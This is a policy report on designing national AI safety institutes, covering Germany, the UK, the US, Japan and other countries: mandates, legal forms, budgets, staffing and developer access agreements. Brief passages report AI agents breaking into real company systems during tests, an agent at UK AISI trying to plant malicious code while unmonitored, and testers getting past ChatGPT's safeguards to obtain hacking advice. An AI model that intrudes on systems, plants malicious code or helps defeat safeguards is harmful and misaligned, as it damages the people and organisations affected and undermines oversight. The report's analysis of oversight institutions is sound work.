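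Germany's split between safety and security creates another gap. In the first phase, the Federal Office for Information Security (BSI), the national cybersecurity agency, handles "security", meaning protection against attacks and misuse. The Federal Network Agency handles "safety", which the news agency dpa-AFX explains as unintended errors, such as a self-driving car noticing an obstacle too late or a medical system missing a tumour. An AI agent that breaks into a real company's computers during a test belongs in both categories. dpa-AFX mentions such incidents at Anthropic and OpenAI and notes that the boundary is not always clear. Loss of control needs a named owner, because otherwise each agency may assume the other is handling it.

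### Research only, or oversight as well

There is wide agreement in Germany that the institute should not regulate. Bitkom has an obvious interest in this, since its members include nearly all the large global technology companies. But Kira's *AI Security Institute* (2025), an entry in the Bundestag's lobby register from a centre that studies AI risks, also calls for an independent scientific institute, not a regulator. The BSI has described the new institute in the same way.

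The main argument for a research-only mandate is that developers are more likely to share unreleased models with scientists than with an authority that might use the results against them. Pralle and colleagues point out that an unclear mandate can also reduce access, because developers need to know whether a scientific partner might later become their regulator.

Germany has weakened this argument by drawing its institute's core from the Federal Network Agency, which is central to enforcing the EU's AI law there, and the BSI, which has enforcement powers over information security. A developer might worry that the Network Agency would use what it learns through the institute to ask the European Commission to act against the company. Pralle and colleagues suggest that the institute could give the two agencies only general findings that don't concern a particular developer. That is sensible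 for a separate organisation, but hard to apply while the agencies supply the institute's core, because colleagues can still share information even if the institute is called non-regulatory.

Research alone also leaves a gap in enforcement. Claudia Plattner, the BSI's president, told *Der Spiegel* in October that rules for AI agents must go beyond voluntary commitments and that a body must check compliance. Presse Augsburg's *BSI kritisiert KI-Anbieter für laxen Umgang mit IT-Sicherheit* reports that she accused all the large providers, American and Chinese, of taking security too lightly. She did not propose that the new institute check compliance. It could still do only research if another authority did the checking and had enough technical knowledge of its own. Without such an authority, the government will be tempted to add enforcement to the institute's work later, which is what developers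 fear.

### Running tests or drawing on other people's

An institute that mostly brings together published research and foreign test results can start quickly and cover more topics. It needs good contacts and staff who can read research well, but it doesn't need a secure computing centre. Japan AISI, for example, chose to build on other countries' evaluations.

Mythos exposed the weakness of that approach. Pralle and colleagues observe that until Germany builds its own capacity, it depends on what partner institutes are willing to share. Foreign testers also choose their own questions. A British test on a simulated company network is useful to a German bank supervisor, but it doesn't show whether the same attack would work against the software German banks use.

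Bitkom therefore wants systematic tests under controlled conditions, with results that others can reproduce, and regular reports for the Chancellery, the ministries concerned and the National Security Council. It expects the cost to be at least €75 million a year after a two-year start-up period. Running such tests also carries risks. Wählisch notes that when an agent under test at UK AISI tried to plant malicious code in July 2026, the institute had deliberately given it internet access and was not actively monitoring it.

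The mandate should list research into better methods as a separate task, because a body that only runs existing tests will find it difficult to judge whether they measure the right thing. Araujo and colleagues explain that the first institutes made research a core function because AI safety was still a young field. UK AISI, for instance, has worked on "safety cases", which are structured arguments that a system is safe in a particular training or deployment setting.

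Most governments will need to do some testing themselves and rely on partners for the rest. Their own tests should cover questions whose answers depend on national systems or secret knowledge. Whatever the split, the mandate should require a regular written assessment, because ministers can use that even in a year when no developer grants access.

Germany intends to test powerful AI but had made little visible progress by autumn. mobiFlip's *Bundesregierung*, a summary of two government answers to parliament in October, reports that the BSI was in contact with Anthropic but had not run its own tests of Mythos. The government planned to expand the institute as an independent assessor of powerful AI. It did not plan a separate report on the overall risks of generative AI, and cited ongoing monitoring and existing European rules instead.

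### The contest between cities, and what Germany had settled

Several cities competed for the institute before anyone had decided its tasks. Bavaria campaigned for Munich, with its technology companies and research community. The Saarland campaigned for Saarbrücken, where DFKI, CISPA and two Max Planck institutes have sites, and its state premier offered help that could include temporarily paying the rent. Individual members of the Bundestag proposed Dresden and Darmstadt, and Bonn had the advantage of hosting the BSI's headquarters.

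The government chose Berlin for the first phase, reportedly to keep the institute close to the ministries. The Saarland's economy minister said he would have preferred a single decision about the whole institute, made strictly on substantive grounds. He had a candidate to promote, but his point is sound, because the right location depends on the institute's work. A body that mainly briefs ministers benefits from being near them, while one that studies AI across society may gain more from a large research campus. The mandate should therefore be settled before the location, but here the government chose the location first.

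| Question | Position by autumn 2026 |
|---|---|
| Regulatory powers | None |
| First phase | A "virtual" institute formed from parts of the BSI and the Federal Network Agency |
| Seat | Berlin for the first phase, undecided for the second |
| Subjects | Security and safety of advanced models at first, with a wider range promised but not defined |
| Legal form | Undecided |

### How the British and American mandates moved

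A carefully written mandate can still change. When the British and American governments renamed their institutes in 2025, they changed different things.

| | UK AISI, February 2025 | CAISI, June 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| Kept | Work on weapons, cyberattacks and loss of control, without regulatory powers | Testing of models in voluntary cooperation with developers |
| Dropped | Bias and freedom of speech | The word "safety" in the name |
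| Added or stressed more | Fraud and child sexual abuse | National security, innovation and American competitiveness |

The British change visibly removed two subjects and gave crime more prominence, but left the institute's main testing work in place.

The American change is harder to trace because it mainly concerned the reasons for the work. Wählisch describes the new mission as giving more weight to national security, innovation and competitiveness, and warns that this can shift research priorities and relations with companies. A centre that must both find dangers in American models and help American companies compete has a reason to judge those models leniently. The new wording doesn't prove that the centre has done so, but it makes favourable results harder to trust. Germany has taken on a mild form of the same problem by adding "opportunities" to its institute's tasks.

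### Whether narrowing is a good idea

Supporters of a narrow mandate argue that it keeps a body focused and helps it survive a change of government. The argument about focus is convincing, especially for a new institute that has not yet hired its experts. Nearly all politicians, whatever their party, want to keep better cyberweapons away from criminals, but an official body that judges bias or free speech will soon be drawn into a political fight.

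The evidence that narrowing an institute's mandate helps it survive a change of government is weak. UK AISI began under a Conservative government, and the Labour government that followed kept it. But the American institute also survived a change of administration, with a mission that had gained commercial aims. We can't tell from two cases whether narrowing saved the British institute. Both may have lasted because the new governments found a use for them.

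The main objection to narrowing the mandate is that it can leave some harms with no body responsible for them. Bitkom answers that other bodies already deal with employment, consumers and data protection. That may be true legally, but a body can be responsible for a problem without being able to investigate it. A labour inspectorate, for example, may have the legal power to examine a hiring system but no staff who know how to test one.

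As a partial solution, Bitkom proposes that other parts of government handle competitiveness and data centres, drawing on the institute's technical expertise when they need it. The same arrangement could work for employment or healthcare. The responsible authority would keep the lead, and the institute would lend it methods or a specialist for a few weeks. This is probably the best compromise for a new body, provided that the government also names the responsible authority for every subject it leaves out of the mandate. If it can't name one, nobody is clearly responsible for that subject, and narrowing the institute's mandate would make that gap worse.

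### Testing the text with five requests

Drafters can check a mandate by giving it and five sample requests to an official who had no part in writing it. The official should be able to tell from the text alone which requests the institute must accept, may accept or must refuse. The table applies this test to Bitkom's proposal and to the German government's public description. Neither is a legal text, so the gaps show what a drafter would still have to settle.

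| Request | Bitkom's proposal | Government's description |
|---|---|---|
| The Chancellery asks whether a new model could help criminals break into banks | Within scope, but no duty to answer | Within scope, but no duty to answer |
| The health ministry asks whether a model trained on genomes could help design a pathogen | Unclear | Unclear |
| The labour ministry asks whether hiring software disadvantages older applicants | Must refuse | Unclear |
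| The Federal Network Agency asks for confidential results on one developer's model | Unclear | Unclear |
| The economics ministry asks which German AI companies could catch up with American rivals | Must refuse | Unclear |

The bank request is the easiest because it is close to the reason Germany wanted an institute, but neither text gives the Chancellery a right to an answer or sets a deadline. The genome request falls under Bitkom's heading of weapons of mass destruction. However, the proposal covers only frontier models, and an official could reasonably doubt that a specialised biological model is one. The government's description refers to "advanced" models, which leaves the same doubt.

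Bitkom's list of exclusions settles the labour request. Under the government's description, one official could argue that unfair hiring is a risk from AI or an unintended error, and another could reply that the council had cybersecurity in mind. The economics ministry could likewise cite the word "opportunities".

The request for confidential results is the most awkward. Both texts say that the institute will not regulate, but they leave open whether it may give evidence to a regulator.

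A mandate along these lines would pass:

- **Must accept:** requests from the Chancellery or a federal ministry about whether any AI model, of whatever type, could seriously help with a cyberattack, a weapon of mass destruction or mass manipulation, or could escape human control. The institute answers by an agreed date or explains in writing what it lacks.
- **May accept:** requests from a public authority for technical help with an AI system in that authority's own field, if this doesn't delay the work above.
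- **Must refuse:** requests to rank or promote companies, to take enforcement decisions, or to give an enforcement authority confidential information about a particular developer. The institute tells the applicant who is responsible instead.

Under this wording, the institute must accept the bank and genome requests, may accept the hiring request, and must turn down the other two. The ban on sharing confidential results needs an exception for immediate danger. The mandate should specify who can invoke that exception, since developers will want to know before they hand over a model.

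The test is neutral between a narrow mandate and a wide one. A government that prefers the DFKI researchers' approach can move the hiring request into the first group, as long as it also pays for people who know how to investigate hiring.

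## Choosing a legal form, a host and a budget

An institute's legal form determines who employs its staff, who signs agreements with AI companies, who pays its bills and who can close it. Few governments have created a new legal entity for this purpose. Most put their institute inside an organisation that already had a payroll, a building and legal status, because that was the fastest way to open.

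The table compares how the main institutes are set up. The headcounts come from Japan AISI's *National status report of AI Safety in Japan 2025* (2026), which compares the institute's size with that of its counterparts. A dash means there is no comparable figure.

| Body | Founded | Host | Legal basis | Staff | Money per year | Main task |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| UK AISI | November 2023 | Science and technology ministry | Ministerial decision | About 200 (March 2026) | About £66 million (September 2026) | Testing and research on advanced models |
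| CAISI, United States | Announced November 2023 | NIST, in the Commerce Department | Executive action, no statute of its own | About 60 (March 2026) | Up to $10 million (fiscal 2026) | Voluntary testing with companies, standards |
| EU AI Office | January 2024 | European Commission | Commission decision, then the AI Act | About 60 (March 2026) | – | Applying the EU's AI law |
| Japan AISI | February 2024 | Information-technology Promotion Agency (IPA) | Government decision | About 30 (March 2026) | – | Evaluation methods and guidance |
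| Singapore | May 2024 | Nanyang Technological University | Government designation | – | – | Research on testing and trustworthy AI |
| Canada | November 2024 | Innovation ministry | Government decision | – | C$10 million (average of the 2024 plan) | Research with outside partners |
| South Korea | November 2024 | Electronics and Telecommunications Research Institute (ETRI) | AI Basic Act, in force since January 2026 | – | – | Evaluation, research, standards |
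| INESIA, France | January 2025 | Network of existing bodies | Government decision | – | – | Coordinating evaluation and research |
| India | January 2025 | Network under the IndiaAI Mission | Government programme | – | – | Research and tools for Indian conditions |
| CnAISDA, China | February 2025 | Network of existing bodies | No separate statute | – | – | Research and contact with foreign institutes |
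| Australia | 2026 | Industry and science ministry | Government decision | – | – | Testing and advice |
| DE-AISI, Germany | August 2026 | Parts of two federal agencies | National Security Council decision | – | – | Analysing capabilities and risks |

The headcounts are rough. The Indian Express reported that UK AISI had about 100 employees in May 2026, and Mint reported more than 100 technical staff in September, so the Japanese figure of 200 probably includes administrators, policy staff and people on loan. The European figure probably leaves people out, since the European Commission has said the whole AI Office has more than 125 staff.

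### Inside a ministry

UK AISI is part of the Department for Science, Innovation and Technology. *Global AI Safety Institutes* (Yoo, Noh and colleagues, 2024) says that it could open without new legislation and that its research team at first reported directly to the minister. Japan AISI observes that the British form brings policy and technical decisions together. This is a considerable advantage for a body that exists to inform ministers.

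Being part of a ministry has also hurt hiring less than one might expect. The institute can pay staff below the senior leaders up to £145,000, a small fraction of what AI companies offer but enough to attract people who want to spend some time in government. It can also keep its work secret fairly easily. Staff sign strict non-disclosure agreements, and the institute shares some of its research only with selected agencies and companies.

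The legal weakness is that a minister can rewrite the institute's remit, move it or close it without asking parliament. Two governments in a row have kept UK AISI, but a later one might not.

Canada placed a small office in its innovation ministry and gave much of the research to partners, chiefly the research organisation CIFAR and the National Research Council. This avoids building a laboratory from scratch and suits questions that take a year or two to answer, but a minister who wants to know within days whether a new model is dangerous needs testers on staff. Yoo and colleagues report that, under an agreement of May 2024, Britain opened its AI computing resources to the Canadian institute for joint research, which has partly made up for the institute's small size.

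Australia also chose a ministry to host its institute, which opened in 2026. Jade Leung, UK AISI's chief technology officer, had travelled to Australia in 2025 to meet government leaders.

### Inside a standards agency

The American centre, CAISI, is part of NIST, which has more than a century of experience in measurement. NIST was a sensible host because it writes voluntary standards and does not regulate, which reassures companies that have unreleased models to share. The centre could also use NIST's administration and laboratories from the start.

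But the centre is far down the chain of command from the people who make decisions. Its director answers to the director of NIST, who answers to the Commerce Secretary. In October 2026 the administration planned to move three senior officials from the centre to the White House, according to CNA's *US AI testing agency officials to move to White House*, citing The Information. A White House official attributed the plan to coordination problems with the Commerce Department. Six months earlier, the Commerce Secretary had invited two White House officials to help manage the centre.

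A host can at least fill a gap in leadership. When the centre's director, Chris Fall, resigned in July after three months, NIST's director, Arvind Raman, took over as acting head (Bennet, 2026, *Chris Fall Steps Down as CAISI Director*). That kept the centre legally able to operate, but Raman already had a full-time job, and in November the centre still had no permanent director.

### Japan AISI and the cost of many supervisors

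Japan AISI is a secretariat inside IPA, a public agency under the economy ministry that also certifies the security of IT products. The Cabinet Office and 12 other ministries and agencies give it direction, and its partners are five public research bodies, including IPA. Yoo and colleagues describe the original arrangement as a conference of ministries that met two or three times a year and a steering committee that met monthly. The secretariat began with five teams and now has six, with about 30 people in total, some of them part-time.

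Using IPA let Japan open its institute only three months after Britain, but Japan AISI's own report describes drawbacks to the arrangement. The institute calls itself a "virtual" organisation, whose members work under different information-management policies and in different computing environments. Its many layers of governance slow its response, and limits on public-sector pay make it harder to hire AI specialists, who are scarce everywhere.

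On 19 December 2025 a policy group of the ruling Liberal Democratic Party published an urgent proposal to strengthen the institute, taking the British one as its benchmark. It asked the government to:

- expand the staff from 30 to 60, beginning with money from the fiscal 2025 supplementary budget
- have every ministry lend staff to the institute, and ministries concerned with digital policy lend several
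- let the institute pay experts more than civil servants earn, on flexible terms
- make the Cabinet Office a joint supervisor, and have it and the economy ministry pay a steady operating grant

The party also wanted developers around the world to commission tests from the institute before releasing a frontier model. Until the institute could do this testing itself, it would rely on other public agencies and private companies.

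A staff of sixty would only match the American centre and would be less than a third of Japan AISI's own figure for the British one. The proposals on pay and steady funding are more useful than the one on headcount because they address problems the institute itself has named. The other two proposals may make things worse. Staff on loan bring good contacts in their ministries, but they are rarely the specialists the institute lacks, and they eventually return. Joint supervision would give the institute a stronger patron but also another body to answer to, when it already complains of too many layers.

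The Cabinet took up the party's main demand on 23 December, four days after the proposal, by adopting an AI Basic Plan that called for roughly doubling the institute's staff immediately. At the end of March 2026 the institute still had about 30 people. Three months is too short a time in public hiring to call the plan a failure, but "immediately" was plainly optimistic.

Japan AISI had a supplementary budget to spend, but the party was still asking for a steady grant. One-off money can buy equipment or a study, but it is a poor basis for hiring a specialist away from a company, because that person will want to know who will pay their salary in the third year. Japan AISI earlier chose to rely on other institutes' evaluations. It now plans to build up its own capacity to evaluate AI systems and use it to test frontier models for misuse, which makes permanent posts more urgent.

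### Inside a research institute

South Korea and Singapore put their institutes where researchers already worked. South Korea's is in ETRI, a large state-funded laboratory. Singapore designated an existing university centre, the Digital Trust Centre at Nanyang Technological University, so it had little to set up.

This form usually makes it easier to hire scientists, who can keep publishing and stay on a research career path. It is less suitable for classified work, because a university or an open laboratory has to build secure rooms and obtain clearances that a security ministry already has. There is also some risk that the host's research plans will shape the institute's agenda, particularly if the host controls promotions.

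#### South Korea's study and its statute

The South Korean government announced its institute at the AI summit in Seoul in May 2024. In September the Software Policy and Research Institute, a public body, published the comparison by Yoo and colleagues, and the institute opened in November. Because the government had already decided to create an institute, the study could influence only what kind it would be.

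Yoo and colleagues described the functions, leadership and organisation of the British, American and Japanese institutes and added short notes on other countries. They recommended tying the institute's work to the national AI strategy through the country's highest AI policy body, working closely with companies, and creating a legal basis for bringing in people and technology from the private sector. The last recommendation is the most valuable, because the government could not create that legal basis just by deciding to.

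The study has gaps that anyone copying its method should avoid. It contains little about running costs or pay, and it does not compare possible hosts, although the government was about to choose one. For Singapore, it describes a new institute at the National University of Singapore but misses the centre that Singapore had designated four months earlier. It also reports that countries had appointed AI experts to lead their institutes, although its appendix shows that the first American director was a lawyer and economic policy adviser.

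The institute opened almost 14 months before its legal basis, the AI Basic Act, took effect on 22 January 2026. The National Assembly had passed the Act in December 2024. Article 12 allows the science minister to operate an AI safety institute and lists its tasks, which include analysing risks, studying evaluation methods and cooperating with other countries.

South Korea's Act says that the minister "may" operate the institute. This gives the institute a firmer legal footing than most of the others, and a recognised legal purpose that makes it easier to defend in a budget round. But the Act doesn't oblige any minister to staff the institute well or keep it open.

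### A network of existing bodies

France, India and China chose to connect institutions rather than build a central laboratory. France's INESIA, which has no legal personality of its own, brings together the national cybersecurity agency, the computer science institute Inria, the national metrology laboratory and a government unit that analyses digital platforms. India's institute connects universities and other research partners around a central hub, and China's CnAISDA connects universities, laboratories and state research bodies.

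A network is easy to announce and avoids a fight over which body loses staff. Each member also keeps its own expertise and laboratories. But a network without legal personality cannot employ a tester or sign an access agreement, so one of its members has to do so. When Britain wanted a French partner in February 2024, a year before INESIA existed, it made an agreement with Inria. A foreign institute might still find it simpler to deal with Inria than with the network.

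Japan AISI's difficulties are the best available evidence on how a network of agencies works day to day, although it has a secretariat and is therefore better off than a pure network. If its 30 people under one director struggle with several sets of information rules, four agencies with four directors will probably struggle more. Germany, whose institute is also "virtual" in its first phase, should expect the same trouble. A network can manage if one lead agency employs the core staff, holds the confidential material and signs for all the members.

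### Inside an authority with enforcement powers

The EU AI Office is part of the European Commission and, unlike the other bodies, can require information from developers and seek fines. Its legal form is the most likely of all to survive, because the AI Act sets out the office's tasks and a new Commission could not drop them without changing the law.

The EU's AI Act took just over three years to pass, from the Commission's proposal in April 2021 to final approval in May 2024. The Commission created the AI Office by its own decision in January 2024, before the Act was approved. The office has to hire under the rules of a large civil service, which are slow and leave little room to match a company's offer. Few national governments could copy this form, because it depends on having a law to enforce.

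### Comparing the budgets

Press reports give three figures for UK AISI's funding. The Indian Express says the government has backed it with £360 million. Mint reports that it received £240 million in 2025 and has an annual budget of about £66 million. Only the last is a yearly figure, and at that rate £240 million would last about 3.6 years.

La Nación's *Staff at the US center for AI safety*, an Associated Press report, puts the American centre's $10 million at about one-eighth of the British budget, which implies a British budget of $80 million. The Indian Express converts £360 million into about $480 million, or $1.33 to the pound. At that rate, $80 million is £60 million. This is a quarter of £240 million, so the estimate may come from spreading the 2025 money over four years. A budget of £66 million would be $88 million. On either figure, Britain spends eight or nine times as much as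 the United States.

The American centre's $10 million is a maximum. Congress directed "no less than" $55 million to NIST's research and measurement work on AI, but "up to" $10 million to the centre, according to the statement that accompanied the budget, quoted in Federal Budget IQ's *FY26 appropriations tech funding in commerce justice and science bill*. *House Letter FY27 NIST CAISI Funding* (2026), in which members of Congress asked for more in April 2026, gives the same sums. The centre's maximum is about 0.5% of NIST's total of $1.85 billion.

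Canada planned a budget of C$50 million over five years, an average of C$10 million a year. This is smaller than the American centre's budget because a Canadian dollar is worth less than an American one.

Dividing money by people shows what kind of body each budget can support:

- **UK AISI:** £66 million ÷ 200 = £330,000 a head, or about $440,000
- **CAISI:** $10 million ÷ 60 = about $167,000 a head

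The American figure covers a specialist's salary and not much else, while the British one leaves money for computing, secure facilities and outside grants. Both figures are rough, because the headcounts are uncertain and other budgets may pay for some of the staff. They also leave out what a host supplies free. Yoo and colleagues note that UK AISI's £66 million excludes its priority access to public computing programmes worth more than £1.5 billion.

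A government drafting its first budget should list computing, secure premises and borrowed staff alongside cash, and say who pays for each. If it wants a laboratory that tests frontier models, the British budget is the realistic guide. Bitkom's estimate for Germany is roughly the same, at least €75 million a year. A country with C$10 million can fund good research and a small expert office, and should limit the mandate to what they can do.

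How long the funding lasts matters almost as much as the amount. Two years of guaranteed funding will often help hiring more than a larger sum that the legislature may withdraw next autumn.

### The legal standing of CAISI

The American centre has no founding statute. It originated in an executive order that President Biden signed in October 2023, according to MeriTalk's *Commerce Dept. Ditches 'Safety' in AISI Rebrand*. President Trump revoked that order on his first day in office in January 2025, and the centre continued under the Commerce Department's general authority. In June 2026, FedScoop's *Bipartisan 'Great American AI Act' draft proposes new federal AI governance framework* reported that Congress had still not formally authorised it.

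Two executive orders in 2026 affected the centre's work without changing this. The first, in June, asked developers to give the government early access to their models. The second, in September, concerned the term "Super Intelligence" and led to the centre's latest name. TechRadar notes that this order covers only non-statutory documents, so it could not have changed the centre's name if Congress had written that name into law.

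Three proposals in Congress would have given the centre a statute:

- **Future of AI Innovation Act:** Four senators, two from each party, introduced it on 26 February. It would also widen the government's power to hire technical AI experts, according to MeriTalk's *Bipartisan Senators Revive Bill to Codify Federal AI Standards Center*. An earlier version had got through a Senate committee in 2024 and no further.
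- **Great American AI Act:** Representatives Lori Trahan and Jay Obernolte published this discussion draft in June. It would authorise $100 million a year for fiscal 2027–29, or $300 million in all.
- **AI Security and Innovation Act:** A House committee approved it unanimously on 25 June. It would authorise $20 million a year for fiscal 2027–32, or $120 million in all, and rename the centre yet again, as the Center for AI Security and Innovation.

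Roll Call's *Federal AI security center measure advanced by House Science* (2026) reports that Obernolte, who sponsored the bill, called its $20 million "insufficient" and offered an amendment to raise it to $100 million. He also proposed removing a limit on how many "critical technical experts" the centre could hire. He withdrew both proposals, saying that the right numbers were not yet known. The committee's chairman, Brian Babin, also supported more money but did not want to endanger the bill.

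None of the three appears to have become law by December. The November elections gave the Democrats control of both chambers from January 2027, when unfinished bills lapse and their sponsors have to start again. *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026) reports that Trahan was reworking another bill on advanced AI, the FRONTIER Act, and might go ahead without Obernolte. The committee vote showed that both parties want the centre to exist, but they have wanted it for more than two years without passing a law.

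### What a law buys, and what it delays

Obernolte argues that legislation would provide continuity. He told a hearing in January that it was unhealthy for each administration to set up a new agency, according to MeriTalk's *Obernolte Plans to Introduce Bill to Permanently Establish CAISI*. A statute would make it harder, though not impossible, to close the centre or change its purpose, and staff and foreign partners could plan further ahead.

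A law can also do things that a minister cannot, such as exempt an institute from civil-service pay scales or impose a duty of secrecy backed by penalties. ICETS, a private association without a law of its own, has to rely mostly on contracts to protect secrets.

Funding is a weaker reason to seek a statute than it may seem. In the United States, an authorisation only permits Congress to spend up to a certain amount, and the appropriations committees still decide each year how much the centre gets. A centre authorised by statute to receive $20 million could get $10 million again. UK AISI has the largest known budget of any of these bodies, and it has no statute.

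Passing a law can take a long time because the bill has to define the institute's purpose, and politicians who all want an institute may disagree about what it should do. At the January hearing, Obernolte valued the centre for producing evaluations that sector regulators could use. Michael Kratsios, the White House science director, also supported a law but wanted the centre to concentrate on standards. Under an executive order, they can leave that disagreement unresolved for years. Having to resolve it in a bill helps clarify the mandate, but does not justify leaving a country without testers in the meantime.

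Bills can also pick up unrelated proposals. The Great American AI Act ran to nearly 270 pages and would stop states from regulating the development of frontier models, which is far more controversial than the centre itself. A short amendment to an existing law is likely to move faster. In a U.S. House of Representatives bill published by Ted Lieu's office, the section on the centre starts by amending the National Artificial Intelligence Initiative Act of 2020, though the bill also contains many other proposals.

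South Korea and the EU avoided the delay by opening their institutes under existing powers and passing the law while the institutes were hiring. Most governments should do the same. The decision to open can name the host and first director and commit two or three years of funding. The law can follow once staff know which powers the institute lacks, and it should cover the institute's required tasks, its staff's duty of secrecy and its freedom to set pay. Headcounts and budget ceilings are better left out, since the sponsor of the American bill was already trying to lift both on the day his committee approved it.

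## Recruiting staff and obtaining access to AI models

An institute that tests AI models needs staff who can test them and developers who will give it access, whatever its legal form. Britain had a team and promises of access in 2023, before it had an institute. It learned in the autumn of 2026 how far it could rely on those promises.

### From task force to institute

In April 2023 the British government announced a Foundation Model Taskforce and gave it £100 million. A government statement published by UK Parliament describes the taskforce's original aim as helping the country adopt safe AI. On 18 June Ian Hogarth, a technology entrepreneur and investor, became chair of the taskforce. He would answer directly to the prime minister, according to IBTimes UK's *Tech entrepreneur Ian Hogarth to oversee AI research*.

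The task force's jobs were safety research, finding new uses for AI in the public sector, and strengthening Britain's AI capabilities. Safety research soon became its main focus. On 7 September ministers renamed it the Frontier AI Taskforce, and in its first progress report, published the same day, it called itself "a start-up inside government" (Frontier AI Taskforce, 2023). techUK's *Frontier AI Taskforce* reports that its advisory board included the AI scientist Yoshua Bengio and the director of the intelligence agency GCHQ.

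In November the government made the task force permanent as UK AISI. The researchers became the core of the new institute, Hogarth stayed on as chair, and the advisory board moved too. The task force's other two functions went to the science ministry. The government promised to keep annual funding at the task force's 2024–25 level until the end of the decade, provided the institute could show it still needed the money.

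Neither body had the legal power to demand access to models. They relied on a commitment by Anthropic, DeepMind and OpenAI to give researchers what BusinessCloud called "deep access".

### What the progress reports counted

When Hogarth arrived in June 2023, the science ministry had one AI researcher, according to the AI Safety Institute's fourth progress report. He measured the team's growth mainly by its members' combined years of work on frontier AI. The figures below for the first report come from *Frontier AI Taskforce first progress report*, which quotes it; those for the second come from Hogarth (2023); and the rest come from the AI Security Institute's *Third progress report* and the institute's own text.

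| Progress report | Frontier AI experience in the team | Other results |
|---|---|---|
| First, September 2023 | 50 years | Advisory board in place |
| Second, October 2023 | 150 years | Research capacity tripled, 11 partner organisations |
| Third, early 2024 | 168 years | 23 new researchers since October, pre-deployment testing begun |
| Fourth, May 2024 | – | More than 30 technical researchers |

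Total years of experience is a reasonable measure when a government starts with one researcher, but a single veteran adds as much to it as a dozen beginners, and it doesn't show staff turnover. Between November and January the team gained only 18 years of experience, although it had taken on 23 researchers since October. The two periods don't match exactly, but either most of the newcomers were at the start of their careers or experienced people had left.

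In its third report, the AI Safety Institute announced that David Krueger, who had helped set up the task force, was returning to academic work after six months. Rumman Chowdhury, whom the task force had presented as a research director in October, would also collaborate in a different way. Two departures are weak evidence about a team of that size, but a new institute should publish how many people join and leave each year, by type of job.

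The partner organisations let the task force start work on subjects before it had hired anyone to cover them. techUK's *First Progress Report Towards Ambitions of the AI Safety Institute* lists nine, including the model-testing group ARC Evals, the security firm Trail of Bits and RAND. Apollo Research and OpenMined brought the total to 11. Japan also relied on contractors before it founded ICETS, but Britain was hiring its own researchers while its partners worked, so it had people who could take over.

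### Pay, hiring rules and conflicts of interest

In his second report, Hogarth described persuading leading researchers to join the government as the hardest part of the job. Computer Weekly quotes the report: "We can't compete on compensation, but we can compete on mission."

The institute pays at most £145,000 (about $195,000). Many of those who joined gave up multimillion-dollar packages, according to a New York Times account carried by The Indian Express. Someone who leaves a $2 million salary for the institute's top salary loses about 90% of their income. Some recruits call the job a "tour of duty", which suggests they may not stay. An institute that recruits this way should have at least two people who know how each important test works.

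Ordinary civil service recruitment is too slow for the AI job market. British departments normally have to hold an open competition for each post, but the Civil Service Commission, which enforces the rule, can allow exceptions for short-term appointments and secondments. *Britain's AI Assurance Approach Needs a Second Act* (Cavanaugh and Camilleri, 2026) credits UK AISI with bringing top technical people into government, and in doing so points to the commission's support for urgent and specialist recruitment. UK AISI's founding paper also included plans for companies and civil society groups to lend staff. These exceptions help at the start, but an institute that fills most of its posts this way will have to recruit again when the terms run out.

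The staff come from intelligence agencies, universities and technology companies, and include weapons inspectors, public health researchers and code breakers. If the Japanese count of about 200 employees is right, roughly half do technical work. The large non-technical share is reasonable, because researchers need colleagues who can negotiate with developers, run a secure building and explain results to ministers, and few machine-learning specialists have done any of these.

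The early leaders also came from both industry and government. Hogarth came from industry, and the founding director, Oliver Ilott, was a civil servant. Jade Leung joined from OpenAI in October 2023 and became chief technology officer in spring 2024.

People with industry experience often have financial interests in AI companies. Hogarth had been an early investor in Anthropic and sold his stake after taking the job. The company was worth about $4 billion at the beginning of 2023 and, as of May 2026, might soon be worth $900 billion. Hogarth could afford to give up that gain, but a junior researcher with shares in a former employer may not be able to, and needs a written rule before accepting an offer. The rule should cover selling shares, staying out of tests of the former employer's models, and returning to the company afterwards.

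Recruits who have cut all ties with an AI company may still be politically unacceptable. In April 2026, the White House removed the American centre's new director, a former Anthropic researcher, within days. Some officials thought the reason was the administration's feud with the company, according to Hindustan Times' *White House Reins In AI-Testing Unit as National-Security Concerns Grow*.

### What the speed cost

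Britain was right to start quickly. It was testing unreleased models within about a year of announcing the task force.

But the institute has not had steady leadership since. Transformer's *UK AISI hires ex-GCHQ AI chief as interim director* reports that Adam Beaumont, formerly chief AI officer at GCHQ, replaced Ilott in September 2025. Leung had become the prime minister's AI adviser the month before and could no longer give the institute her full attention. Beaumont was still interim director in May 2026, but Henry de Zoete was director by September. In November, de Zoete and Nate Burnikell signed *Letter to Prime Minister Andy Burnham from AI Security Institute* (2026) as the institute's directors.

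The government also failed to make the companies' promises firmer. The best time to ask for detailed written terms, or to prepare a law, was 2023, when the companies' chief executives were meeting the prime minister and wanted to look responsible. Three years later Britain still depended on their goodwill, and by then the American government wanted a say as well.

### What a voluntary access agreement covers

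In a voluntary access agreement, a developer agrees to let an institute test its models, usually before release. The institute tells the developer about any faults it finds and keeps the developer's commercial secrets confidential. No law requires the developer to sign, and it can stop cooperating without penalty.

The founding paper wanted the companies to allow "unhindered" safety evaluations and to let the institute share the results "as appropriate". Both phrases leave room for argument. A usable agreement has to settle more practical questions:

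- which models it covers, including those the developer uses only internally
- which version testers receive, and through what connection
- when testing starts and how long it lasts
- what the developer will disclose about training and safeguards
- who sees the results, and who can delay or prevent publication
- what happens if the developer changes the model after the test

When UK AISI's testers find a weakness, they give the details to the developer, which tries to fix it and reports back. In one case, the testers got past the safeguards on OpenAI's newest ChatGPT in about six hours and obtained hacking advice. Developers have a selfish reason to take part, because skilled attackers help them find weaknesses to fix.

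Agreements can also go beyond single tests, as with the AI Security Institute's memorandum with Google DeepMind on joint research. In the United States, the Commerce Department assigned CAISI to make voluntary agreements with developers when it reorganised the centre in June 2025, as Capacity's *Trump overhauls Biden-era AI Safety Institute to create new 'Innovation Centre'* reported.

### What testers can learn at each level

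If a chatbot refuses every question about making a nerve agent, a tester with an ordinary account can't tell whether the model is unable to answer or its safeguards are blocking the answer. The difference matters because someone may later find a way around the safeguards, or steal the model and remove them.

| Level of access | What testers can find out | What they still can't |
|---|---|---|
| Public interface | How the released product behaves and whether users can get round its safeguards | What the model could do without safeguards, or anything about an unreleased model |
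| Version with fewer safeguards | How much the model could help an attacker | Whether the finished product's safeguards work, or whether the model met similar test questions in training |
| Internal information about training, safeguards and the developer's own tests | Whether training explains a surprising result, and where the developer already expects trouble | How people will use the model after release, or whether the developer has left something out |

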